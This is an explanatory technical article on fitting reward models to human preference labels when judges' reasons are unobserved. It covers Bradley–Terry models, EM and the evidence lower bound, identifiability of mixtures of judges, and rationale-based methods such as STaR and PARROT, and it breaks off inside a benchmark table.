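# Training reward models from preference data when the reasoning behind judgements is unobserved

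## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

A reward model gives an AI system's output a numerical score meant to match human preference. To train one, developers have people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each pair, then adjust the model until its scores agree with the picks. The preference label usually records only the pick. It leaves out the person's reasons, the qualities they weighed and the standard they applied, all of which influenced the pick. Statisticians call an unrecorded influence a hidden or latent variable, and they have standard methods for fitting models that contain one. Several research groups applied those methods to reward models in 2025 and 2026.

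### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Reward models matter mostly because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The adjustment usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the score is "at best a proxy objective" and optimising a proxy too much makes the result worse. The language model can inherit the reward model's errors about people's preferences.

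Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response the judge preferred. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to email a professor about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The judge preferred the polite draft. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to politeness and professionalism, which is plausible, but a judge who cared only about getting a usable draft would have given the same label.

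To turn labels into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of the two responses. The model says

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only the difference between them matters. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an older idea in economics called random utility, in which the judge perceives each response's score plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell-shaped curve), the result is exactly the logistic formula.

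Training then looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)),

and the developer minimises its average over the dataset. A model that puts the chosen response ahead by 2 incurs a loss of 0.13 on that pair, and one that puts it behind by 2 incurs 2.13. In practice, as Lambert describes, the score comes from a language model with a small linear layer on top that converts its final internal state into a single number.

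### When the loss is convex

A convex function curves upward everywhere, so any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. Whether the Bradley–Terry loss is convex depends on how the score is built.

Suppose first that the score is linear in fixed features, so that s(A) = θ·φ(A), where φ(A) is a list of numbers describing the response and θ is the list of weights to learn. The score gap is then d = θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)), and the loss on a pair where A won is log(1 + e^(−d)). The second derivative of this loss with respect to d is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is always positive, so the loss is convex in d. Because d is linear in θ, the loss is also convex in θ, and so is its sum over all pairs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

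Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, used this convexity to bound the error of the fitted weights. In the directions that the data's feature differences cover, the error shrinks roughly as the square root of the ratio of features to comparisons. In a direction where the compared responses never differ, the loss is flat, so the data give no information about the weights. Their features come from a fixed language model with its last layer removed. They note that this is a simplification, since OpenAI's InstructGPT, one of the systems they analyse, also updated the features during reward training.

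The argument fails once the features change too, because the loss is still convex in the score gap but the gap is no longer linear in the parameters. The curvature of the loss gains a second term, −(1 − σ(d)) times the curvature of the gap, which can have either sign. For example, suppose A is the chosen response and the gap is d = a·b, a network with two layers of one weight each. The loss is 0.31 at both a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, but 0.69 at their midpoint, a = b = 0. A convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. The loss is still convex in b if a is held fixed, and in a if b is held fixed. Such functions are called biconvex, and they come up again wherever a method learns both features and their weights. The point a = b = 0 also has zero gradient without being a minimum, so a training run that starts there stays there.

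### Three things that may be hidden

The Bradley–Terry model treats everything it omits as noise and assumes that the noise has the same size for every comparison. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that this hides whether judges split evenly because two responses are about equally good or because one has a serious flaw that takes effort to spot. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true gap in value multiplied by the judge's attention, plus a default term for influences such as the order of presentation. Without the default term, a true gap of 2 at attention 0.1 and a true gap of 0.2 at full attention both give a 55% preference, and a Bradley–Terry fit assigns both pairs the same small gap. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because a subtly misleading answer has the kind of flaw that takes effort to spot. Recording more than the label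 might help. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times provided information about the size of the gap that single labels lacked.

A hidden-variable model treats part of that noise as structured. In the literature, the letter z stands for quite different things, which are worth distinguishing.

One candidate for z is the rationale a judge might write if asked. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, have a language model write an evaluation of the responses, which a second model reads before it assigns scores. Here z is the written evaluation, which could be any text. The only supervision is the preference data, with no human-written reasoning to copy.

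The unobserved reasoning z can also be a list of continuous numbers representing features and the weights on them. *VRM* (2026) assumes that each prompt has hidden weights on several objectives, along with hidden features of meaning, and that the score depends on both. For a prompt that invites a harmful response, the weight on safety would be high.

The hidden variable z may also be the criterion a judge applied, or the type of judge who applied it. Fang and colleagues survey mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, in which each of a few sets of scores accounts for some share of the judgements. *Users as Annotators* (2025) fits a model of user behaviour with its own hidden variables. In a mixture, z takes only a few values, which makes the computation far easier. Inferring a judge's type also has a statistical advantage over inferring a rationale. The type stays the same across all of a judge's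 labels, so they all provide evidence about it, whereas only one label provides evidence about each rationale.

### Averaging over the hidden variable

Whatever z stands for, the probability of a label takes the same form. Let x be the prompt with its two responses and y the label. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z).

The first factor, the prior, is the probability of each value of the hidden variable z before anyone sees the label. The second is the probability of the label given that value, usually computed with a Bradley–Terry model whose scores depend on z. The sum is the marginal likelihood of the label. If z is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

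We fit the model by maximising the sum of log p(y|x) over all judgements. This is difficult because the logarithm sits outside the sum over z, so it does not split into separate terms for the prior and the scores. The objective can also be hard to maximise even when each component's score is linear. Fang and colleagues describe the objective for mixtures as non-concave, which is equivalent to a non-convex loss. When z is text, a more basic problem is that nobody can list every value to sum over.

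The standard way round is to maximise a lower bound. Take any probability distribution q(z) over the hidden values, and multiply and divide by it inside the sum:

log p(y|x) = log Σ_z q(z) · (p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z)).

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

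log p(y|x) ≥ Σ_z q(z) log (p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z)).

The right-hand side of this inequality is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It can also be written as

ELBO = (average over q of log p(y|x,z)) − KL(q ‖ p(z|x)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when they agree. The first part rewards hidden values that explain the label. The second charges for departing from the prior. The shortfall between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood is exactly KL(q ‖ p(z|x,y)), the divergence of q from the posterior, which is the distribution of z once the label is known. The bound is therefore tight when q is the posterior and loose otherwise.

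Expectation-maximization (EM) follows directly. In the E-step, hold the parameters fixed and set q to the posterior, which Bayes' rule gives as

p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x).

The M-step holds q fixed and maximises the average over q of log p(z|x) + log p(y|x,z) with respect to the parameters. The logarithm is now inside the sum, so the prior and the scores can be fitted separately, each as a weighted version of an ordinary problem. The E-step makes the bound equal to the log-likelihood at the current parameters and the M-step raises the bound, so a full round never lowers the likelihood. The procedure may still stop at parameters that are not the best. If a full M-step takes too much computation, a single gradient step can replace it. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) describes this variant and several others. Variational methods replace the exact posterior with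 an approximation, which loosens the bound but makes the computation feasible.

EM is a form of alternating optimisation, which updates one group of unknowns while the others stay fixed and then swaps. In EM the two groups are the distributions q and the model's parameters. A cruder version assigns each judgement to its most probable hidden value and refits the model as if that value had been observed. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* calls this hard assignment, as opposed to EM's soft assignment, and warns that it discards information whenever other values are nearly as probable. Alternation also suits problems without probabilities over z, such as learning features and weights by updating one while the other stays fixed, then swapping.

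### A judge who attends to correctness or style

A small example shows every step. A judge compares responses A and B. With probability 0.7 the judge attends to correctness and then picks A with probability 0.9. Otherwise the judge attends to style and picks A with probability 0.2. The hidden variable is what the judge attended to, and the marginal likelihood of A is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.

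The posterior probability that the judge attended to correctness is 0.63/0.69 = 0.913 if they pick A and 0.07/(0.07 + 0.24) = 0.226 if they pick B. Either label shifts the odds strongly, but it doesn't establish what the judge attended to. Nearly a quarter of the B choices came from a judge who was attending to correctness.

In the same example, a poor choice of q loosens the bound. When A is chosen, the log-likelihood is log 0.69 = −0.371. The ELBO equals this value when q is the posterior, but drops to −0.557 when q is the prior (0.7 and 0.3). Lee and colleagues accept a gap of this kind, using the prior as q to avoid training another language model to approximate the posterior.

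Now suppose that 100 such choices come in and 80 of them are for A, where the model expected 69. Keep the two rates, 0.9 and 0.2, fixed and use EM to update only the weight on correctness. The E-step gives each A choice a 0.913 share of correctness and each B choice a 0.226 share. The M-step sets the new weight to the average share:

(80 × 0.913 + 20 × 0.226)/100 ≈ 0.776.

The predicted share of A rises to 0.776 × 0.9 + 0.224 × 0.2 ≈ 0.743. This is closer to the observed 0.80, and further rounds close the remaining gap.

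| EM rounds | Weight on correctness | Predicted share of A | Log-likelihood of the 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.690 | −53.11 |
| 1 | 0.776 | 0.743 | −50.94 |
| 2 | 0.812 | 0.768 | −50.33 |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.782 | −50.14 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.800 | −50.04 |

Hard assignment does worse here. It attributes every A choice to correctness and every B choice to style, so the weight rises to 0.80 in one round. The next round produces the same assignments, so the procedure stops. Its predicted share of A choices is 0.76, below the 0.80 in the data.

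EM finds the best weight in this example because only one number is unknown and the log-likelihood is concave in it. The example also assumes that we know how a judge behaves under each criterion. Without that knowledge, many other explanations would fit the 80 choices equally well, including a judge who attends to correctness half the time and picks A with probability 0.9 when doing so and 0.7 otherwise.

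## Deciding whether choices alone can reveal the hidden part

A developer normally has to use the same labels to estimate both how often judges use each criterion and how they behave when they use it. If several explanations fit those labels equally well, the developer can't determine which is correct by collecting more labels or using a better optimiser.

A hidden quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a setting of a model's parameters as identifiable if no other setting gives the same choice probabilities, apart from settings that only swap the names of the hidden groups. The definition ignores sampling error and computing time, so an identifiable model may still be impractical to fit.

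A model is strictly identifiable if it is identifiable at every possible setting. It is generically identifiable if any exceptions have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume among the possible settings, just as a line takes up no area in a plane.

### Many explanations for one preference rate

In the earlier example, with weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on style, and rates of choosing A of 0.9 and 0.2, A received 69% of the choices. Equal weights with rates of 0.9 and 0.48 also give 0.45 + 0.24 = 0.69. The two explanations predict the labels equally well, but after a choice of A, the posterior probability that the judge attended to correctness is 0.913 under the first and 0.652 under the second. If exactly 69% of the labels favour A, both explanations maximise the likelihood, and EM started at either will stay there.

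Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out the full set of explanations for a single rate. They describe a population of judges with three numbers:

- μ is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B, here 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38.
- α is the share of responses in which the judge had no real preference and had to pick anyway, which they model as a fair coin flip.
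- τ is the variance of μ from one judge to another, which measures lasting disagreement.

Anonymous labels determine μ but allow every combination of α and τ with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². If 69% of the labels favour A, for example, no test on them can distinguish between three cases: every judge leans towards A to the same degree (τ = 0), 69% of judges always pick A and the rest always pick B (τ = 0.86), or 38% always pick A and the other 62% have no preference. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise the system in the second and let judges abstain in the third.

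### What training learns when it ignores the hidden part

Ordinary reward training avoids the problem by fitting one score per response for everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that these scores rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats each other option. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a separate score for each response and a small penalty on large scores.

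At the best fit, the gradient is zero. Leaving the penalty aside, this means that each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed win rates. A response's predicted total rises with its score, so the response with the larger observed total has the higher score.

Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each row of the table gives the share of judges who prefer that row's response to each of the others.

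| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Most judges prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, yet B has the highest Borda score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these rates puts B about 0.3 above A, so the model predicts that judges choose A over B 42% of the time, when they actually do so 60% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists among the Borda rule's known faults that it can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. There is a case for B, since no judge ranks it last. The problem is that a developer who fits the model adopts a voting rule without having decided to use one.

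The ranking also depends on which responses are in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the result in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often it is sampled. In the example, B stays ahead only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. With less of C, A wins, even though the judges' preferences are the same. Shirali and colleagues found that, among 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 and the top answer for 136. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) found in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near-duplicates of a response can also significantly change the reward that standard training learns.

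Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model ranks responses by the average of the judges' scores if the hidden influence adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. That condition fails when a minority cares far more than the majority, and the ranking can then differ from the average. In their example, most users of an admissions assistant come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training lowers the reward for mentioning the grant, even though the information would help the minority much more than it bothers the majority.

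Their experiment shows that the effect can matter for safety. In the HH-RLHF dataset of chatbot conversations, half the labels record which response was more helpful and half record which was more harmless. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response for 3.7% of a set of jailbreak prompts. A model trained on all the labels, without knowing which standard applied to each, preferred it for 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method is still limited by what labels can reveal, because it assumes that the hidden context affects the two responses independently. That assumption is false here, since labellers applied the same standard to both responses in a pair, but the estimated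 ranges were still useful.

### When two hidden groups are recoverable

To recover hidden groups from anonymous choices, we need an assumption that links one pair to another. The Bradley–Terry model provides one because, within a group, the score gaps between A and B and between B and C determine the gap between A and C.

With n items and two groups, each group has n − 1 free score gaps, and the weight of one group is also unknown, so there are 2n − 1 unknowns. The data give one rate for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four items give too few rates (6 for 7 unknowns), but five items give 10 rates for 9 unknowns.

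These equations are nonlinear, so they can have several solutions even when there are enough of them. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with five or more items, the solution is unique up to swapping the two groups for all settings outside a set of measure zero. They rewrote the equations as polynomials and showed that if the system has exactly two solutions at one suitable setting (the truth and its swapped copy), it has exactly two at almost every setting. They then used computer algebra to confirm that one example with five items has exactly two solutions. Each further item adds equations that are linear in its two unknown scores, so the result extends to longer lists.

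The exceptions are easy to find. Suppose 70% of judges share one set of scores and 30% have exactly the opposite scores. If the majority picks A over B with probability p, the overall rate is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. Now suppose 40% have the majority's scores and 60% choose by coin flip. The overall rate is again 0.3 + 0.4p, so the two populations match on every pair. Exactly opposite scores are a measure-zero coincidence, but the true and false explanations also predict almost the same rates when scores are nearly opposite, which can happen with positive probability. Telling the explanations apart could then take a very large number of labels.

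This result is encouraging but narrow. Zhang and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two groups, how many labels are enough and whether an efficient algorithm exists. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues still described many questions about these mixtures as open. The theorem also requires the exact rate for every pair on the list, whereas a preference pair supplies one label on two responses to one prompt. A neural reward model can share information between prompts, but the theorem does not cover scores computed by a network.

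### Why the impossibility results do not contradict this

Several papers prove that anonymous or binary choices cannot reveal people's preferences. Each proof requires the learner to succeed for every population, allows populations more varied than two Bradley–Terry groups, or restricts the learner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can recover the ranking by average utility for every population, even from unlimited comparisons. They assume that judges always pick the option they value more, so the labels don't directly show how strongly judges prefer it. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to judges who choose with some randomness, including Bradley–Terry judges, provided there are at least two responses and two types of judge.

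The 69% rate shows why, because it is consistent with an average score that favours either A or B. If all judges are alike, A's score is 0.8 higher than B's. But if three-quarters of judges pick A with probability 0.92 (a score gap of 2.4), and the rest favour B by 9.2 and almost never pick A, the rate is still 69% and the average score favours B by about 0.5. Some cases like this are enough to prove impossibility, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow exceptions and assume two groups and at least five items. Shirali and colleagues say that additional assumptions might make it possible to identify judges' types from anonymous data.

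In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) assume that the score is a weighted sum of known features and that each judge makes one binary choice. The weights can follow any distribution. If half the judges have weights β and half have −β, every pairwise rate is 50%, whatever β is. A population with strong, evenly divided opinions therefore looks the same as an indifferent one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a similar case in which half the judges rank one option first, half rank it last and every rate is 50%. If there are only two groups, such exact opposition is one of the rare cases where choices don't reveal the weights. The problem is common when the distribution is arbitrary, because replacing equal numbers of judges with weights β and −β with judges who choose by coin flip changes no rate.

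*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger negative result. It assumes that people's utilities follow a normal distribution in which the utilities of different items may be correlated, so that people who like one item tend to like certain others. For three or more items, infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise rates. This has no exceptions, because the model always has more unknowns than rates. With five items there are 10 rates and 13 unknowns, after fixing the arbitrary zero and scale, whereas a model with two Bradley–Terry groups has only 9 unknowns. In economics, *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) had already allowed any distribution over rankings and found that choices from varying sets of options only partly determine it.

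Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, describe adapting to a new person from binary labels alone as fundamentally impossible, even with unlimited data and expressive transformers, the networks behind language models. But they prove only that a transformer with a single simplified layer fails for some people. That layer averages the labelled feature differences and applies a fixed linear map, which cannot undo the nonlinear relationship between preferences and labels. The failure comes from this architecture rather than from the binary labels. In their setup the features are known and vary in every direction, so ordinary logistic regression on enough labels known to come from one person would recover that person's weights.

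### Why the features and weights remain ambiguous

Even when the score itself is identifiable, its parts may not be. Many methods factorise the score as s = w·φ, where φ is a list of learned features of the response and w is a list of learned weights for the judge or prompt. Low-rank reward methods do this. For any invertible matrix M, replacing φ with Mφ and w with (M⁻¹)ᵀw leaves the score unchanged:

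((M⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Mφ) = w·φ.

Suppose the true features are accuracy a and politeness p, and a judge's score is 2a + p. A model could instead learn the features a + p and p, with weights 2 and −1. This gives the same score, because 2(a + p) − p = 2a + p. Someone reading the learned weights would conclude that the judge dislikes politeness, when the judge actually likes it.

Collecting more choices, whether pairs, triples or full rankings, cannot settle this because both descriptions give the same scores. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by assuming known features. A developer could also collect ratings of named qualities or restrict the weights. Requiring the weights to be positive, for example, rules out some matrices but usually not all. Without such data or assumptions, a factorised model can predict choices well, but its individual weights have no fixed meaning.

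Written reasoning has the same ambiguity. Suppose one model is trained to write rationales and another to score responses given those rationales. Swapping the roles of two rationales in both models leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The labels alone therefore can't ensure that the models use a rationale in its ordinary sense. The language model's earlier training or some further constraint has to do that.

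### What other kinds of data add

Recording who made each judgement helps mainly because it shows which choices came from the same person. If someone made only one judgement, recording their identity adds little unless the developer knows something else about them.

Suppose each judge in the 69% example has one lasting criterion and makes the same comparison twice. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate between judges minus the rate within judges equals τ/2, so we can use the repeated labels to distinguish explanations that single labels could not.

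| Explanation of the 69% rate | Two different judges disagree | One judge disagrees with their earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.7 and 0.3, rates 0.9 and 0.2 | 43% | 22% |
| Weights 0.5 and 0.5, rates 0.9 and 0.48 | 43% | 34% |
| All judges alike, rate 0.69 | 43% | 43% |

Two answers per judge reveal how much lasting disagreement there is, but working out the weight and both rates takes at least three, since there are three unknowns. The method also assumes that a judge's answers are independent given the judge's type. A judge who remembers the first answer would violate this assumption and look more consistent than they are. More seriously, repeated choices can reveal stable types of judge but not a reason that applied only to a single judgement. If judges choose a criterion afresh each time, one judge's answers disagree as often as two judges' do, so the repeats show nothing about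 the criteria.

Shirali and colleagues used linked choices to estimate how much score gaps vary between people, then corrected the training objective towards the average score. When every type of judge labels every pair, a better method is to fit only the pairs on which all types agree. Among these pairs, the log-odds that all types chose A equal the sum of their score gaps, so the fit recovers the average. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The experiment redrew the simulated labels until all three types agreed, whereas with real judges every pair with a disagreement would be lost. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any consistent loss of this direct kind must discard those pairs. Training a separate reward model for each type and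 averaging the scores keeps them, but requires more training.

A full ranking also links choices, because they all come from one judge. Plackett–Luce models extend Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a choice of the top item, then of the next from those left, and so on. Fang and colleagues report that, with complete rankings of ten items, a mixture of these models is generically identifiable for up to 24 groups, although exceptions exist with six or more. The guarantee for pairwise data covers only two groups.

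Asking each judge to pick the best of three responses can be enough to reveal the hidden part, even if each judge answers only once. If half the judges score three responses 1, 0 and −1 and the other half score them −1, 0 and 1, every pairwise rate is 50%, as it would be for indifferent judges. But when offered all three, these judges pick the middle response 24% of the time, whereas indifferent judges would pick it 33% of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that such choices identify the whole distribution of judges' weights on the features, if the features are known and vary enough and the number of judges is unlimited.

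Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices also identify the correlations in their normal model, and gave an estimator that runs in polynomial time. The number of observations it needs grows as the square of the number of items, which is close to the best possible. But their bound on that number also contains the factor 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three items. At γ = 0.1 this factor is 10²⁴, so the bound is not useful for estimating how many labels a real project would need.

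Other additions take little extra effort. Letting judges abstain directly measures α, the share of responses with no real preference. Response times, which Xing found informative about the size of a score gap, also help when judges have different preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to give a consistent estimator of the average preference, even when judges are anonymous. The estimator relies on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold and so decides faster when the preference is strong. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

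Of the additions considered here, only stated reasons bear directly on the reasoning behind a single judgement. They can also name features that choices leave ambiguous, but collecting them does not guarantee identification. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) gives conditions for a similar problem in economics, where survey answers stand in for a person's hidden type. The type must stay the same between the survey and the real decision, and people of different types must give different answers. For preference labels, the criterion a judge reports must be the one that produced the choice, and judges using different criteria must give different explanations. A judge who always writes "clearer and more helpful" fails the second condition, even if the remark is honest.

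## Inferring written reasoning from a known label

Labels alone cannot ensure that the words in a rationale have their ordinary meaning, so a method that recovers written reasoning has to rely on a language model that can already read and argue. The most direct way is to show such a model a preference pair with its label and ask it to explain the choice. A second model then learns to write similar explanations from the pair alone, because the label is unavailable when the reward model is in use.

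The two steps approximate expectation-maximization. Explaining known labels stands in for the E-step, which requires samples from the posterior p(z|x,y). The M-step is ordinary supervised training of the second model on those explanations, treating each one as if the judge had written it. The E-step is harder, because a model that explains a label on request isn't necessarily sampling from the posterior.

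### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the label

A developer can sample from the posterior without giving the model the label as a hint. The model reads the pair, writes a rationale and picks a response, and the developer keeps the rationale only if the pick matches the label. The probability that the model writes a rationale z and the developer keeps it is p(z|x)p(y|x,z), which is the posterior up to a constant, so the kept rationales are exact samples from the model's own posterior. In the example of the judge who attends to correctness or style, the judge chooses A because of correctness in an average of 63 out of 100 simulated judgements, and because of style in 6. If only the A choices are kept, correctness accounts for 63/69 = 91.3% of them, which matches the result from Bayes' rule.

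This is called rejection sampling, and its drawback is that it can take many attempts. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05, it needs 20 attempts on average to reach it. Developers therefore cap the number of attempts, and hard pairs tend to drop out of the training set. With one attempt per pair, a label with probability p enters the training set with probability p, so the average update follows the gradient of p instead of log p. A label at 0.1 then gets a ninth of the weight of a label at 0.9, and training concentrates on labels the model already predicts well.

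Zelikman and colleagues proposed a remedy for questions with known answers in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The model tries each question once unaided. If it fails, the researchers show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there, a step they call rationalization. The model trains on the reasoning that reached correct answers, and the cycle repeats. As a simpler alternative to rationalization, they tried collecting more varied attempts by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. This consistently gave worse models than STaR without hints. Higher temperatures made it much more likely that a correct answer came with incorrect reasoning, and training on bad reasoning hurts generalisation.

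In 2023 Phan and colleagues extended the approach with TRICE. Lee, Bai and colleagues describe TRICE as using Markov chain Monte Carlo to find rationales that fit both the generator and the correct answer. This method builds a sequence of samples, each depending on the one before, whose long-run distribution is the posterior. It can be slow for language models.

In *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025) put several of these methods into one framework. They approximate the E-step with a single sampled rationale per question and the M-step with gradient updates on the samples whose answer is correct. The methods differ only in how they draw the sample. Rejection sampling, which they ran with one attempt and with five, never shows the model the answer. STaR shows it the answer after one failed attempt. Their own scheme, prompt posterior sampling,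 shows it the answer every time, which amounts to running only STaR's rationalization step.

They compared the schemes on three sets of multiple-choice questions (ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA), using two language models with 3 billion parameters, 2,000 training questions per set and five rounds of training. Prompt posterior sampling was consistently the most accurate, even though STaR always kept more data. Rationales from prompt posterior sampling were also generally shorter. When asked how a broken bone heals, one model at first went through all four options and chose "adaptation". After training, it explained how new tissue forms and answered "cell division".

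This is a little surprising, because rejection sampling draws from the model's true posterior and prompting with a hint does not. But the true posterior includes bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer, and a hint can lead the model to better reasoning than it would have found unaided. The result may not carry over to reward models, because each of these questions has one correct answer, for which a sound argument exists, and the comparison included no preference pairs.

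In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested the version without hints on preference pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the judge on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. Before training, the judge agreed with 67.75% of held-out labels. Training it on the rationales that had reached the recorded label left agreement almost unchanged, at 67.4%. A variant that also used the failed rationales, training the model to make successful ones more probable than failed ones, reached 73.9%, about the same as a Bradley–Terry reward model.

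This is probably because a label with two possible values is a weak filter. A rationale with a random verdict matches a preference label half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when there are four possible answers, so more of the rationales that pass the filter are useless.

### PARROT phase by phase

In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the label-shown approach to preferences between images. Their method, Preference-Anchored Rationalization (PARROT), produces a reward model, also called RationalRewards, that judges images generated or edited by an AI system. They match each phase of the method to a part of the ELBO: the distribution q, the first term (the average over q of log p(y|x,z)) or the KL term (the divergence of q from the prior).

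**Label-anchored generation builds q.** The teacher is Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a vision-language model. It receives the user's request, the images and a hint stating which image the human preferred. It compares the two images on up to four aspects: faithfulness to the request, faithfulness to the source image, physical and visual quality, and the rendering of any text. For each aspect it writes a justification, scores both images from 1 to 4 and names a winner, then ends with a summary. Wang, Wei and colleagues include the hint because even strong models misjudge subtle visual details. The choices of Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate judge in their tests, differed from human preferences on about a quarter of the pairs in one benchmark.

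The consistency check acts on the first term. The teacher now receives the rationale without the label and predicts which image is preferred. The rationale is kept only if the prediction matches the label, and about 72% pass. If the label can't be recovered from a rationale, log p(y|x,z) is low, so dropping that rationale raises the average.

**Distillation targets the KL term.** The student, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, learns to write the surviving rationales without seeing the label. The divergence can be written as

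KL(q ‖ p(z|x)) = (average over q of log q) − (average over q of log p(z|x)).

Since q is fixed at this stage, only the last part depends on the student. Minimising the divergence therefore means making the teacher's rationales as probable as possible under the student, which is what supervised training does.

The consistency check fits the theory less well, because raising the first term can lower the bound. Suppose the judge who attends to correctness or style has chosen A. Attending to style usually leads to B, so a consistency check would reject every rationale that attributes the choice to style, and q would put all its weight on correctness.

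| Distribution q after a choice of A | Average of log p(y\|x,z) | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior (0.913 correctness, 0.087 style) | −0.236 | 0.135 | −0.371 |
| After the check (correctness only) | −0.105 | 0.357 | −0.462 |

The first term improves by 0.131, but the divergence grows by 0.222. Using the check amounts to assuming that a judge's reasons determine the choice, while in the underlying model they only make it more or less likely. This is the same loss of information that made hard assignment do worse than EM.

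EM's guarantee that a full round never lowers the likelihood doesn't apply to PARROT either. The guarantee requires q to be the posterior of the model being trained, whereas PARROT takes q from a different, larger model and goes through the phases only once. The ELBO still helps explain what each phase is for, but it doesn't prove that the pipeline improves the fit.

Wang, Wei and colleagues add another step outside the ELBO. Training an image generator requires a score for a single image, so the teacher also rates each image separately, using the surviving comparison as a reference. They instruct it not to mention the reference and to write as if the judgement were its own. The student learns from both the ratings and the comparisons.

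### What the benchmark results isolate

PARROT used 30,000 preference pairs for image editing, from EditReward, and 50,000 for text-to-image generation, from HPDv3 and RapidData. The consistency check left about 21,600 editing pairs and about 36,000 generation pairs. The table gives the percentage of human preferences that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
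|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training (8B) | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
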